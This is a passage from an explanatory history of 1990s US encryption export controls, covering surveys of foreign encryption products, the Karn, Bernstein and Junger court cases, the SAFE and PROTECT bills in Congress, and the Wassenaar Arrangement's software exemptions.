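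At least 167 of the 805 products used at least one of five ciphers that the team classed as strong. Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys, appeared in at least 123 products, the Swiss cipher IDEA in 54, Blowfish in 36, the Canadian CAST-128 in 12 and RC5 in two. The cipher counts add up to more than 167 because many products offered several ciphers.

At least 21% of the foreign products thus used strong encryption. The true share was higher, since the list of five strong algorithms left out RC4 with 128-bit keys and MISTY, a Japanese cipher with keys of the same length. But many of the remaining products offered only DES, which EFF had broken in 56 hours the previous July. American companies had been free to export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan since the end of 1998, so a foreign DES program no longer gave buyers anything they couldn't get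 from an American one. The number of foreign products that mattered to the 1999 debate was therefore much closer to 167 than to 805.

Neither number measures use, since a hobbyist's free program and a bank's security system each count once. The team's questionnaire had an optional question about units sold, but the report gives no totals. John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* that the report offered no evidence that people abroad were actually using encryption (reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 2002). In September 1998, a Commerce Department advisory panel with members from industry had warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' effects.

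The scattered figures on adoption suggest that it was low everywhere. Denning cites a December 1996 report that only 10% of about 650,000 public web sites offered SSL. At about that time, RSA Data Security, an American supplier, expected more than 100 million copies of its encryption software to be in use within months. Its code, built into other companies' products, was probably more widely used than most of the 570 foreign products on TIS's list combined, though often with export-grade keys.

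Check Point, an Israeli company, was one exception. It led the world market for firewalls in 1997 with a 23% share, and said in 1999 that more than 17,000 networks used its software for virtual private networks, which are encrypted links between offices over the Internet. A survey that recorded sales would have given Check Point far more weight than it got from its handful of entries in a database.

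### Was the quality comparable?

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign and American products were, on average, of comparable quality. They based this on the experience of NAI Labs, which had bought a number of foreign products through ordinary channels over the years, downloaded many more, and found both good and poor products among the foreign and the American ones. The report omits the number of products the laboratory tested, the criteria it used, and the results. Its profiles of nine leading foreign companies draw heavily on the companies' own descriptions.

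This was the impression of people who knew the field and whose employer stood to gain from looser export rules. It is enough to support the claim that some foreign products were as good as American ones, but a claim about average quality would require testing a sample of products.

The government's opposite claim was no better supported by public evidence. *Encryption*, a chapter of the Commerce Department's 1999 report on its foreign policy controls, said that American encryption was superior "on the whole". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the department was relying on a 1995 study's evaluation of 28 foreign products, which was inked out in public copies. The chapter also said the study had found claims of widespread foreign availability to be inaccurate. That goes further than the study's published summary, in which the NSA confirmed a "significant number" of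 foreign security programs. A year later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* dropped the claim of superiority and acknowledged that encryption use was growing overseas and that foreign products were still being developed.

Foreign ciphers and code were better evidence. When the US government invited designs in 1997 for a cipher to replace DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. Anyone could also inspect the code of free foreign software such as SSLeay. None of this guarantees a good product, since most failures come from the code around the cipher. But a careful buyer needed only one sound program, so the average quality of foreign products mattered less than both sides implied. It mattered more for careless buyers, whose messages the NSA had the best chance of reading.

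### Selling against the export rules

Hoffman and colleagues found plenty of evidence, nearly all of it on web sites, that foreign firms used the American rules in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and "no backdoors". Utimaco, a German company, guaranteed that its products were free of any national requirement to deposit keys. Data Fellows told customers that its encryption came from Europe and so fell outside ITAR. RPK Security advertised that it did its research in New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain, while it ran its sales from San Francisco.

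JCP, a British firm, wrote that an "amateur attack" had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours. EFF's search took the same time, but it needed a purpose-built machine, and its target was DES, which was still the US government's own standard.

The advertisements show that vendors expected the controls to matter to buyers. They are not evidence of sales or quality, and the researchers had gone looking for them. But the Commerce Department agreed that some foreign producers used US controls as a marketing tool. The advisory panel thought the key-recovery policy had made matters worse, because foreign governments and local security firms often told customers that every American product had a back door. In January 1999, India's defense research organization warned a government agency that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on. The agency replied that it might require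 Indian banks to buy Indian security software.

### The 2016 survey

Schneier and colleagues repeated the exercise during a later dispute over proposals, which they opposed, to make companies build in access for the police. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for entries, which brought in about 600 products, and then searched app stores, code repositories and Wikipedia lists. They found 865 products in total, 546 of them foreign, and were still finding more when they stopped.

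The drop from 805 foreign products to 546 probably means little, because the counts used different methods and products tended to stay on the older list once added. Very few products from 1999 were still there in 2016. Product counts are also harder to interpret when code is open. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, groups in France, Germany and Tanzania each continued it, so one program of unknown national origin became three foreign products.

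The later survey assessed quality no more rigorously than the earlier one. It relied on marketing material and found no reason to think foreign products were better or worse. It did have one strong piece of evidence that the 1999 survey could not have had: foreign cryptographers had designed AES, the cipher that replaced DES.

Foreign vendors in 2016 seldom mentioned possible NSA back doors in American products, and the most widely used products were still American. Foreign competitors may never have been much of a threat to the large US software companies, or they may have lost their best selling point when most controls ended in 2000. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

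### How the evidence fares under the legal test

The foreign-availability test never bound the government on encryption, but it is useful for sorting the evidence. BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, lists its four parts as availability in fact, a non-US source, sufficient quantity and comparable quality. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a claim should include the foreign source's production or sales figures and enough technical detail to compare quality, but the surveys had little of either.

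Most of the listed products clearly had a non-US source. PGP, with its mixed American and foreign origins, was a harder case.

TIS received its orders quickly in Maryland, but that does not prove the same programs were available in fact to a buyer in Beijing. The Commerce and NSA study suggested that some governments may have licensed DES exports to the United States more freely than exports elsewhere. Free software on the Internet largely closed this gap in access, and Russia, the main target of the Cold War controls, already had eight products of its own on the 1993 list.

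The remaining two criteria gave different answers for different products:

| Type of product | Comparable foreign product | Did it make the control ineffective? |
|---|---|---|
| File encryption on a PC | DES programs by 1993, some weaker than their labels | Yes, for buyers who chose carefully |
| Email | PGP 2.0, September 1992 | Yes, for people willing to install it |
| Web servers | SSLeay from 1995, once its early bugs were fixed | Only in part, because exported browsers stayed at 40 bits |
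| Online banking | Brokat's applet, October 1996 | Yes, for banks that bought it |
| Firewalls and private networks | Check Point and others, by 1999 at the latest | Probably, given Check Point's sales |
| Word processors, spreadsheets and databases | None found in 1995 | No |

The answers in the last column also depend on what the control was for. By the military standard that BIS sets for hostile countries, the control on strong ciphers had failed by the mid-1990s. But the Commerce Department's stated purpose was broader, to slow the spread of encryption that would make it harder to obtain information about terrorists, drug smugglers and hostile governments. Many of those people would use whatever software came with their computers, and general-purpose software was usually American, with export-grade encryption or none.

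## What did the courts make of foreign availability?

No plaintiff won a ruling by arguing that strong encryption was already available abroad. Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued the government in 1995 or 1996 over encryption source code they wanted to export or publish. Plaintiffs who won rulings did so by arguing that source code is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

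A plaintiff has to prove different things to argue that a control is futile than to argue that it violates free speech. The futility argument requires evidence about foreign supply and about what the NSA can read, and the evidence about the NSA is secret. A plaintiff arguing free speech could win even if no foreigner had encryption, because the dispute is about what source code is and how the licensing procedure works. The remedies differ too. If a judge had accepted the futility argument, American firms might have been free to export finished products that had foreign equivalents, such as browsers, whereas the speech argument mainly helped people who published source code.

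According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), courts almost never reviewed export decisions, and about the only way exporters could get a hearing was to claim a violation of a constitutional right.

### Karn's book and diskette

Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. In March he asked about a diskette containing the book's source code. The department classified the diskette as a munition in May and rejected his appeals. He sued in September 1995.

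Karn's simplest claim was that it was arbitrary to treat the same code differently on paper and on disk. Federal courts can normally set aside an agency's arbitrary decisions, but the Arms Export Control Act bars them from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles. Karn argued that this bar applied only to the general wording of the Munitions List, and that a court could still decide whether the list covered a particular diskette. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, rejected that reading because he thought it would let every disappointed exporter sue. Congress had also barred similar claims about civilian goods with military uses, and he found it implausible that it had allowed them for weapons.

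The bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Richey considered the free speech claim. He assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech. The government wanted to restrict the diskette because encryption hides foreign communications, not because of any idea the code expressed. He therefore applied the fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about burning draft cards. A restriction passes if it is within the government's constitutional power, furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

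Karn argued that the ciphers on his diskette were either already widely available abroad or so weak that the NSA could break them, so the control restricted his speech for no benefit. Richey answered that Karn was trying to "disguise a disagreement with the foreign policy judgment of the President" as a dispute about facts. The President had judged that the spread of encryption would harm the country, and Richey let that judgment stand even though similar software was on the Internet. He wrote that he would not look into the question even if it were factual.

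Richey did add that without the control, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. This is true but a weak answer, because another copy of a cipher does not make a target who already has it more secure. The stronger answer is that a ready-made copy helps people who would not otherwise bother. Richey used that reasoning only to justify treating the book and the diskette differently, which he found rational because typing or scanning the code from the book took more time and effort.

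Karn lost on every claim. The ruling did not bind other judges because it came from a trial court, but it covered foreign availability more fully than any other ruling in the three cases.

### Executive Order 13026

While Karn's appeal was pending, the administration prepared to move control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, where the statutory foreign-availability test would ordinarily have applied. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), ruled out the test in advance. Clinton determined on November 15 that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that neither the public nor a court could examine the facts about foreign availability without exposing classified information.

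On that basis he ordered that the Export Administration Act's foreign-availability provisions would not apply to encryption. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding whether to grant a license or remove a particular product from control, but did not have to act on them. The order's last section stated that the order created no right to judicial review.

Clinton's order required no finding of foreign availability and set no deadline, so it went well beyond the override that Congress had written into the Export Administration Act. He issued it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law on national emergencies that presidents had used to continue export controls whenever the Export Administration Act lapsed, as it had in August 1994.

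The determination about harm was defensible, since ordinary American products could bring strong encryption to people who would never look for a foreign program. The claim about secrecy was too broad, because the order treated even public evidence as unfit for a court. The NSA's ability to break encryption was certainly secret, but the trade association's survey of foreign products had used public sources.

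Clinton also directed officials to treat encryption software as a device because of what it could do, not because of any information it conveyed. That wording was a response to the speech argument. Accordingly, when the Commerce Department issued its rules on December 30, it denied encryption software the exemption that other publicly available software had.

### The government's second answer to Karn

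The appeals court in Washington heard Karn's case on January 10, 1997. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (1999) called the hearing a "battle of the metaphors", since both sides looked for older situations that resembled source code. Eleven days later the judges sent the case back without ruling on the Constitution. The legal basis of the controls had changed, and IEEPA, unlike the arms export law, had no clause barring judicial review.

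Karn then asked the appeals court to order a hearing on the evidence. His petition named two factual questions: whether the code was available internationally and how exporting it would actually affect national security. The judges let the trial court decide whether to hold a hearing.

First he had to apply again, this time to Commerce. The department refused him in August 1997 and again in November, citing the President's determination both times. He amended his complaint, and the government moved to dismiss it on February 16, 1998, according to Venable (1998), his law firm.

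In that motion, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Hunger, Lewis, Garvey and colleagues, 1998) argued that the courts could not review the decision even without a statute barring review. It relied on earlier rulings that judges have no workable standard for deciding what belongs on a control list, including *United States v. Martinez* (1990), which concerned cryptographic devices.

The government argued that, if the court did review the decision, Karn's experience showed that the diskette differed from the book. He had scanned the book's Triple DES code to show how easy scanning was. The scanner misread the digit 0 as the letter O, the printed code contained errors, and the program still gave wrong results after he thought he had fixed them. The government counted five rounds of correction. But Karn did get the program working, and the government accepted that a skilled person could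 do so.

The motion also took up foreign availability directly. Its legal answer was that Karn's claim of irrationality required only a rational basis for the rule, and a rule can be rational even if it covers some items it need not. Its factual answer had several parts:

- A diskette could reach people who had no Internet access.
- Serious users were less likely to trust free programs from unknown sources, which might contain bugs or viruses.
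- The existence of foreign products showed neither how widely people used them nor how well they worked.
- Karn himself expected foreign demand for his diskette.

The point about use was good, since the surveys of foreign products had the same weakness. The point about trust was less convincing for this diskette, because a foreigner who doubted a copy found on the Internet could compare it with the printed book, which anyone could export.

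According to Venable's *Plaintiff's Reply Memo* (1998), Karn was by then seeking judgment without a trial on only two issues, free speech and the President's use of emergency powers. On February 18, 1999, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia finally agreed to hear evidence. Its order, *Karn v. United States Department of State*, limited the hearing to whether the diskette and the book differed materially for someone trying to produce a working program. The hearing would not cover foreign availability, which Karn had named in his petition two years earlier.

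### Bernstein and the licensing procedure

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he noticed that the munitions rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns an input into a value, usually short, from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a method of building an encryption system around a one-way hash function. Fletcher (1999) writes in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

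In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish his work. The department said he needed one for the source code, a plain-English version of it, and an academic paper about the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, so the court could hear Bernstein's constitutional claim despite the bar on judicial review. On December 9 of that year she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Three weeks later Commerce issued replacement rules, which Patel struck down on the same ground in August 1997 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997).

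She used a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Under that test, officials who license speech must decide within a short, fixed time, courts must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and justify any refusal. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An internal appeal could take any "reasonable" time, and the regulations allowed no judicial review of the result. Officials could refuse a license simply by calling the export contrary to national security or foreign policy interests.

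The lack of judicial review had defeated Karn's claim that the government was acting arbitrarily, but in Bernstein's case it was a reason Judge Patel struck down the rules. She did not need to know which ciphers the NSA could break or what encryption foreigners were using, because the faults were in the text of the regulations.

Patel came close to a futility argument when she discussed the exemption for printed code. The government's lawyers conceded that, with the exemption, the rules would hinder only less skilled foreigners. Patel answered that the people who posed the greatest threat were also likely to make the effort to use printed code, so the exemption undermined the purpose of the rules. But her point was about American books that anyone could export. She quoted Clinton's determination about foreign products when describing the regulations, but did not assess it. She also held that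 she could not review whether he had exceeded his emergency powers by transferring control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department.

Patel barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone who used, discussed or published his program. Two weeks later she suspended the order pending appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

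The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one on May 6, 1999. Writing for the majority, Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. When the government objected that source code can also control a computer, she replied that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it, and that code can be expressive even if it also has a function. In its motion against Karn, the government had partly answered this by noting that a computer can run programs in some languages, such as BASIC and Perl, directly from their source code.

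Fletcher mentioned foreign availability only in a footnote, in a list of exemptions that covered other software but not encryption. Foreign availability might have mattered if the government had claimed that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, which can justify a prior restraint. That claim would have been hard to make about software already circulating abroad. The government did not make it, so the judges had no reason to consider foreign availability.

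Fletcher called the holding narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the form in which Netscape and Microsoft shipped their browsers. That omission would also matter to anyone citing the case to argue that model weights are speech. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought that people usually exported encryption code to use it rather than discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

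The ruling did not last as precedent. On September 30, 1999, the appeals court withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* because its judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (Hug, 1999). Commerce loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and in April the appeals court returned the case to Patel. EFF lists a letter Bernstein sent to Commerce two days after the new rules came out, asking what they meant.

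Bernstein was not satisfied and kept the case going for three more years. According to his web site, cr.yp.to, the government backed away from its regulations at a hearing in October 2002. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because there was no longer a live dispute. LinuxSecurity's *cold war encryption laws stand but not as firmly* reports that she did so only after the Bush administration said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the rules.

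Two of Bernstein's lawyers, Cohn and Tien (2008), later wrote that in his case and Junger's, computer programs were "declared protected speech" and the encryption regulations "declared unconstitutional". Judges had declared both, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case, and no appeals court ruled the regulations unconstitutional in Junger's.

### Junger and the surviving precedent

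Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post several encryption programs on his web site to show students how computers work. Posting them counted as an export because foreigners could download them. In July 1997 Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed a license, but that he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without one, even though it contained encryption code. He challenged the rules themselves and never applied for a license.

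Junger lost in the trial court. In *Junger v. Daley*, Gwin (1998) disagreed with Patel's view that anything written in a language is speech, pointing out that the First Amendment does not protect "fighting words." Patel had compared source code to recipes and instruction manuals, which are functional and still protected. Gwin replied that a recipe only instructs a cook, while source code does the encrypting.

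He accepted that programmers sometimes use code to exchange ideas. But he applied a test for expressive conduct, such as wearing an armband in protest, and found that exporting code did not convey a clear enough message to qualify. He also counted the exemption for print in the government's favor, because it left people free to publish their ideas. Patel had treated the same exemption as evidence that the rules made no sense.

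On April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed Gwin in *Junger v. Daley*. Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. He did not strike down the regulations, which Commerce had changed in January, but sent the case back for Gwin to consider the new version under the *O'Brien* test.

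Junger's case is therefore the main surviving precedent from the three. Junger made this point in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, noting that Bernstein had won in two courts but no longer had an appeals court opinion in his favor. Later courts have cited the Sixth Circuit ruling, including the Second Circuit in a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs.

Martin's opinion also left more room for arguments about foreign availability than Richey's had in Karn's case. Richey had applied *O'Brien* while refusing to examine whether the control did any good. Martin cited *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision on cable television, and wrote that the government must do more than assert a harm. Under *Turner*, it must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it. A court applying that standard could reasonably have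 asked how a license requirement in Cleveland kept a program from someone who could download an equivalent from Finland. The government could have replied, as it had to Karn, that most people abroad would never look for one. The Sixth Circuit did not decide the question.

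## How was foreign availability argued in Congress?

Judges declined to examine whether foreigners already had strong encryption. Congress could have rewritten the export laws to make foreign availability decisive, and members introduced several bills to do so between 1993 and 1999, but none became law. Officials opposing the bills developed an argument for the controls that held even if good foreign products were easy to get.

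### Walker's testimony and the Cantwell bill

On October 12, 1993, a House trade subcommittee held a hearing on encryption exports. According to EFF's *Notes from House Hearing on Cryptography Export Controls* (1993), the public witnesses included Zimmermann, Lotus Notes developer Ray Ozzie, and Stephen Walker of TIS. An NSA representative spoke afterward in a secret session.

Walker had worked for the Defense Department for 22 years, including a period at the NSA. He showed the members several foreign encryption programs and reported his survey's count of 264 foreign products. But officials had already changed their objection. In July, a government representative had told a federal advisory board that the existence of foreign products was not enough, and that someone had to measure their effect on the market. Walker replied that the Commerce Department asked only for proof of existence in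 similar cases, and that officials would delay by continually demanding more evidence. Walker overstated his case, because the Export Administration Act also required comparable quality and sufficient quantity, though it did not require any particular market share.

One of his best examples came from his own company, TIS. The British Ministry of Defence was interested in using TIS's email encryption program for unclassified messages to its suppliers. TIS could not export the program, even to a close ally, because it used DES and RSA. Its British office therefore hired British scientists to rewrite the program from the same international specifications, using versions of DES and RSA already available in Britain. Walker believed that TIS could then import the British version into the United States. The export control had delayed the sale and moved the programming abroad.

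Two House members who attended the hearing, Maria Cantwell of Washington State and Donald Manzullo of Illinois, introduced *H.R. 3627* (1993) on November 22. It would have let companies export most mass-market encryption software without a license. Cantwell then pursued the proposal through H.R. 3937, a bill to renew the Export Administration Act. According to the campaigners' chronology in *HR 3937 now a dead end; House Rules Comm results* (1994), the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in May 1994 and the Intelligence Committee "gutted" it in June.

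On July 20, the day the bill was due on the House floor, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Cantwell, and she decided not to press the issue. Gore (1994) promised two studies and said the controls would be reassessed based on their results. He also offered to work with industry on a voluntary form of key escrow that used no secret algorithm and let private companies hold the keys. He disagreed with Cantwell about how much the controls hurt industry and how much relaxing them would harm security, but he did not deny that foreign products existed.

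Cantwell got little she could enforce. Gore promised the first study within 150 days of the renewal bill's passage, but the Act lapsed that August without renewal. He had not promised to lift any control if the studies found good foreign products. The administration still ordered a market study late that year, which became the Commerce and NSA study of 1995.

### What the bills would have required

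Senator Conrad Burns of Montana sponsored the Pro-CODE bills of 1996 and 1997, which would have freed mass-market encryption for export and barred mandatory key escrow. In the House, Bob Goodlatte of Virginia introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in February 1997 and a new version in February 1999. John McCain introduced the PROTECT Act in the Senate in April 1999.

| Bill | What would have allowed export | Who would have decided | Deadline |
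|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3627, 1993 | General availability of the software | Nobody, since the exemption was automatic | None needed |
| SAFE, 1997 | General availability, or for hardware a comparable foreign product | Secretary of Commerce, for the hardware finding | None |
| SAFE, 1999 | A technical review for many products; for others, a comparable foreign product was one ground | Secretary of Commerce | 15 days for the technical review |
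| PROTECT, 1999 | No license up to 64 bits; above that, general availability or a comparable foreign product expected soon were among the grounds | An advisory board, if the Secretary agreed | 15 working days |

Supporters used foreign availability to argue for all these bills, but in the first two it was not the main legal test. Cantwell's bill defined software as "generally available" if a company offered it to anyone without restriction, for example in shops or by mail. An American word processor on sale in Seattle would have qualified even if no foreign company made anything like it. Exporters would have avoided the disputes about quality and quantity that a foreign-availability test tends to cause.

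The 1997 SAFE Act did contain such a test for hardware. The Secretary would have had to approve an export after finding that a foreign supplier already sold a product "offering comparable security" abroad and that no effective restrictions limited its sale. An American maker of encrypting network equipment could, for instance, have pointed to an Israeli competitor that sold freely across Europe. The clause did not specify what evidence the Secretary should accept. It also set no deadline, so a reluctant Secretary could have put off the decision. The Export Administration Act did set a deadline, and the license requirement lapsed if the Secretary missed it.

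A House subcommittee soon made this clause largely redundant by amending the bill to exempt generally available hardware as well. The amended bill also exempted products with interfaces for outside encryption, which would have ended the rule against "crypto with a hole" and let Netscape ship a browser that foreigners could plug SSLeay into.

PROTECT gave foreign availability a larger role. The bill would have created a board of officials and private members to decide whether an encryption product above 64 bits was generally available, or whether a comparable one would soon be available abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, an exporter could have gone to court if the Secretary rejected the board's finding. The President could still have blocked the export on national-security grounds, without judicial review. Because products expected abroad soon would have counted, American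 firms would not have had to wait for a foreign rival to reach the market first.

McCain had taken a different approach two years earlier. His 1997 bill with Bob Kerrey of Nebraska, S. 909, set a 56-bit limit on exports and favored key recovery. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in place of Pro-CODE that June. Supporters of SAFE pointed out that volunteers had found a 56-bit key on the day McCain and Kerrey introduced their bill. But the administration generally favored S. 909, and Attorney General Janet Reno said it was the only bill that came close to meeting law enforcement's needs.

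### The case for the controls

The most important point against the bills came from Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, who thought that unencrypted intelligence sources were likely to start encrypting if Congress relaxed the controls. The House Committee on National Security (1997) quotes him as saying that the United States obtained "a substantial amount of significant intelligence information from unencrypted sources".

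The argument concerned people who had never looked for encryption. An arms dealer, for example, might use an American email program that sent messages unencrypted. He could have downloaded PGP but hadn't bothered. If the program's next version encrypted everything automatically, the NSA could no longer read his messages, even though he had made no decision about security. Defense Secretary William Cohen therefore told Congress that the threat was unbreakable encryption "as a standard feature of mass market communication products".

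A list of foreign products did not rebut this argument, because a program that few people installed did little to hinder the NSA. The argument also fits the evidence that encryption use was low everywhere and that most general-purpose software was American. Its weakness was that the controls worked by keeping everyone's communications readable, including those of banks and companies in friendly countries. The argument also depended on American firms keeping their lead. Representative Loretta Sanchez, who opposed the controls, warned that foreign companies were catching up and that leading American cryptographers might leave.

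William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, testified that SAFE would do "irreparable harm to national security". Much of the agency's evidence was secret, and members drew different conclusions from it. Patrick Kennedy of Rhode Island wrote that a classified NSA briefing had convinced him that SAFE would nullify many of the country's defense investments. Crowell and FBI Director Louis Freeh also gave members of the International Relations Committee a classified briefing, but most of those voting on SAFE a month later still refused to weaken it.

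The FBI worried more about domestic policing. Reno, Freeh and six other officials told Congress in a July 1997 letter that most people still stored and sent data unencrypted, so there was time to make key recovery standard before encryption became common. They cited a terrorist who had planned to blow up 11 airliners and had encrypted files on his laptop, which was seized in Manila. They also cited a drug trafficker who had used a telephone encryption device to frustrate a wiretap.

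These cases showed that encryption could obstruct investigations, but they were poor evidence for export controls, since both men had obtained encryption while the controls were in force. They were somewhat better evidence for key recovery, the officials' other proposal, although a criminal could still have chosen a foreign program without it. Police and prosecutors' associations wanted Congress to require key recovery in all encryption products, and in September Freeh raised the possibility of requiring it in products made in or imported into the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration insisted that its policy had not changed.

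The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (1997) disputed that encryption was widely available abroad, citing a study that had found such claims "not entirely accurate". It said that foreign encryption had not come into widespread use, and that only a few countries besides the United States produced encryption, some of them only specialized products or mainly hardware. The committee was right about use, but TIS had listed products from 28 countries in December 1996.

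The committee added that American technology manufacturers held at least 75% of the global market despite the controls. This share suggested that the industry as a whole was surviving, though encryption firms could still have been losing sales. It also supported Minihan's case, because the features American companies built into their products would reach most of the world's users.

The House Committee on International Relations (1997), siding with SAFE's supporters, replied that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments already had access to hundreds of foreign products, so the controls mainly hurt law-abiding users. It also thought the administration was wrong to assume that other countries would adopt key recovery. The first point did not answer Minihan's argument, though it was strong in the case of organized adversaries, who had reason to look for good encryption.

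### How the committees rewrote SAFE

Five House committees reported on the 1997 bill, the *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*. The International Relations Committee kept the exemptions. Its chairman, Benjamin Gilman, proposed letting the President block exports he believed would endanger national security, but lost by 22 votes to 13.

The Committee on National Security, as the Armed Services Committee was then called, replaced the export section by 45 votes to 1 on September 9. Its version had no foreign-availability test. The President would have set the maximum strength that companies could export without an individual license and reviewed it every year. Stronger products would have needed a license issued with the Secretary of Defense's agreement. The Congressional Budget Office expected the President to keep the limit at 56 bits, so the committee's version would largely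 have put the existing controls into law, although the bill had been written to end them.

Jane Harman of California, who voted for the change, wanted foreign availability to be considered again. She suggested that the President assess foreign products and explain why American companies should not be allowed to export encryption of the same strength. She also thought that controls by one country alone would not work because encryption spread so easily.

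The same committee found a drafting problem in SAFE. The hardware clause covered any computer "with encryption capabilities", so a company could perhaps have loaded encryption software onto a supercomputer and demanded permission to export the machine. The Commerce Department's witness, Reinsch, agreed that the bill would undo a recent House vote to control supercomputer exports. The Commerce and International Relations Committees dealt with this in their 1999 versions of the bill by stating that the government could still control encryption products for reasons other than encryption.

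Two days after the National Security Committee's vote, the Intelligence Committee went much further. Its version would have made it a crime, from February 2000, to sell encryption in the United States unless authorized officials could get immediate access to the readable text. The ban would also have covered imports, so Americans could not lawfully have bought foreign products without such access. An advisory board would have evaluated foreign availability, including that of software on the Internet, but the President could have ignored its advice.

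The House Committee on Commerce (1997) kept SAFE's main export provisions and rejected mandatory key escrow. It tried to help the police instead with a national center for decryption research and prison terms of up to ten years for a first offense of using encryption to conceal a felony. The House therefore had incompatible versions of one bill, some that would have freed exports and another that would have restricted encryption at home.

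Much the same happened in 1999. The Commerce Committee kept most of SAFE but let the Secretary refuse particular exports that would harm national security. The International Relations Committee lowered the standard of evidence for refusing an export from "substantial" to "credible".

The Armed Services Committee returned to the subject at a hearing on July 1 (House Committee on Armed Services, 1999) and rewrote the bill later that month. Its version again let the President set the limit, and barred courts from reviewing his decisions. It also required a survey of foreign market shares at least every six months, which would have supplied the evidence that Walker's critics had asked for in 1993. The Intelligence Committee set a limit of 64 bits for exports without an individual license. For stronger products, it no longer insisted on government access to the readable text, a considerable retreat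 from its 1997 position.

### Why none of the bills passed

The 1999 version of SAFE had 259 backers in the House, counting Goodlatte and his 258 cosponsors, well above the 218 needed for a majority of the full House. The Rules Committee had to choose which committee's version would go to the floor, but the House never voted on any of them. McCain's PROTECT bill, which had only seven cosponsors, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee without amendment in June 1999 but went no further.

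The administration opposed both bills. Even with the vote of every House backer, SAFE would have been 31 votes short of the 290 needed to override a veto in a full House. The administration could also loosen its own regulations without Congress, which gave opponents an alternative to offer wavering members. Gore had offered studies in 1994, and in 1998 he proposed talks with industry. That April, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (1998) wrote to Clinton that they hoped the talks would succeed but still strongly supported legislation. When the administration announced in September 1999 that it would lift most of the controls, both bills were still waiting for a floor vote.

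## Did allied governments join the controls?

Eight friendly countries supplied nearly three-quarters of the foreign encryption products on the 1999 list. If their governments had adopted the American rules, American exporters would have had much less to complain about. Most of these governments controlled some encryption exports, and in December 1998 those in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control more. But they kept an exemption for free software, and few wanted key recovery.

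### The rules the allies inherited

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods, including encryption, from the Soviet bloc. One member could veto another's export license (Shehadeh, 1999, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports*).

In 1991 CoCom decided to lift its controls on mass-market software, including programs in the public domain. Most members changed their national rules to match, according to the OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998), a survey of the rules in its 29 member countries. CoCom dissolved in March 1994, and in 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it, with 33 members that included Russia and other former targets of the controls. Wassenaar's members agreed on lists of goods to control, but each government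 decided for itself which exports to license. The arrangement was not a treaty, and no member had a veto.

The 1991 exemption survived in the Wassenaar lists as the General Software Note, which freed two kinds of software at any key length:

- **Mass-market software.** Shops, mail-order firms or telephone sellers had to offer it to anyone from stock, and buyers had to be able to install it without much help from the supplier.
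- **Software "in the public domain."** The publisher had to let anyone pass it on without restriction. Copyright did not disqualify a program, so the note could cover free software whose authors kept their copyright.

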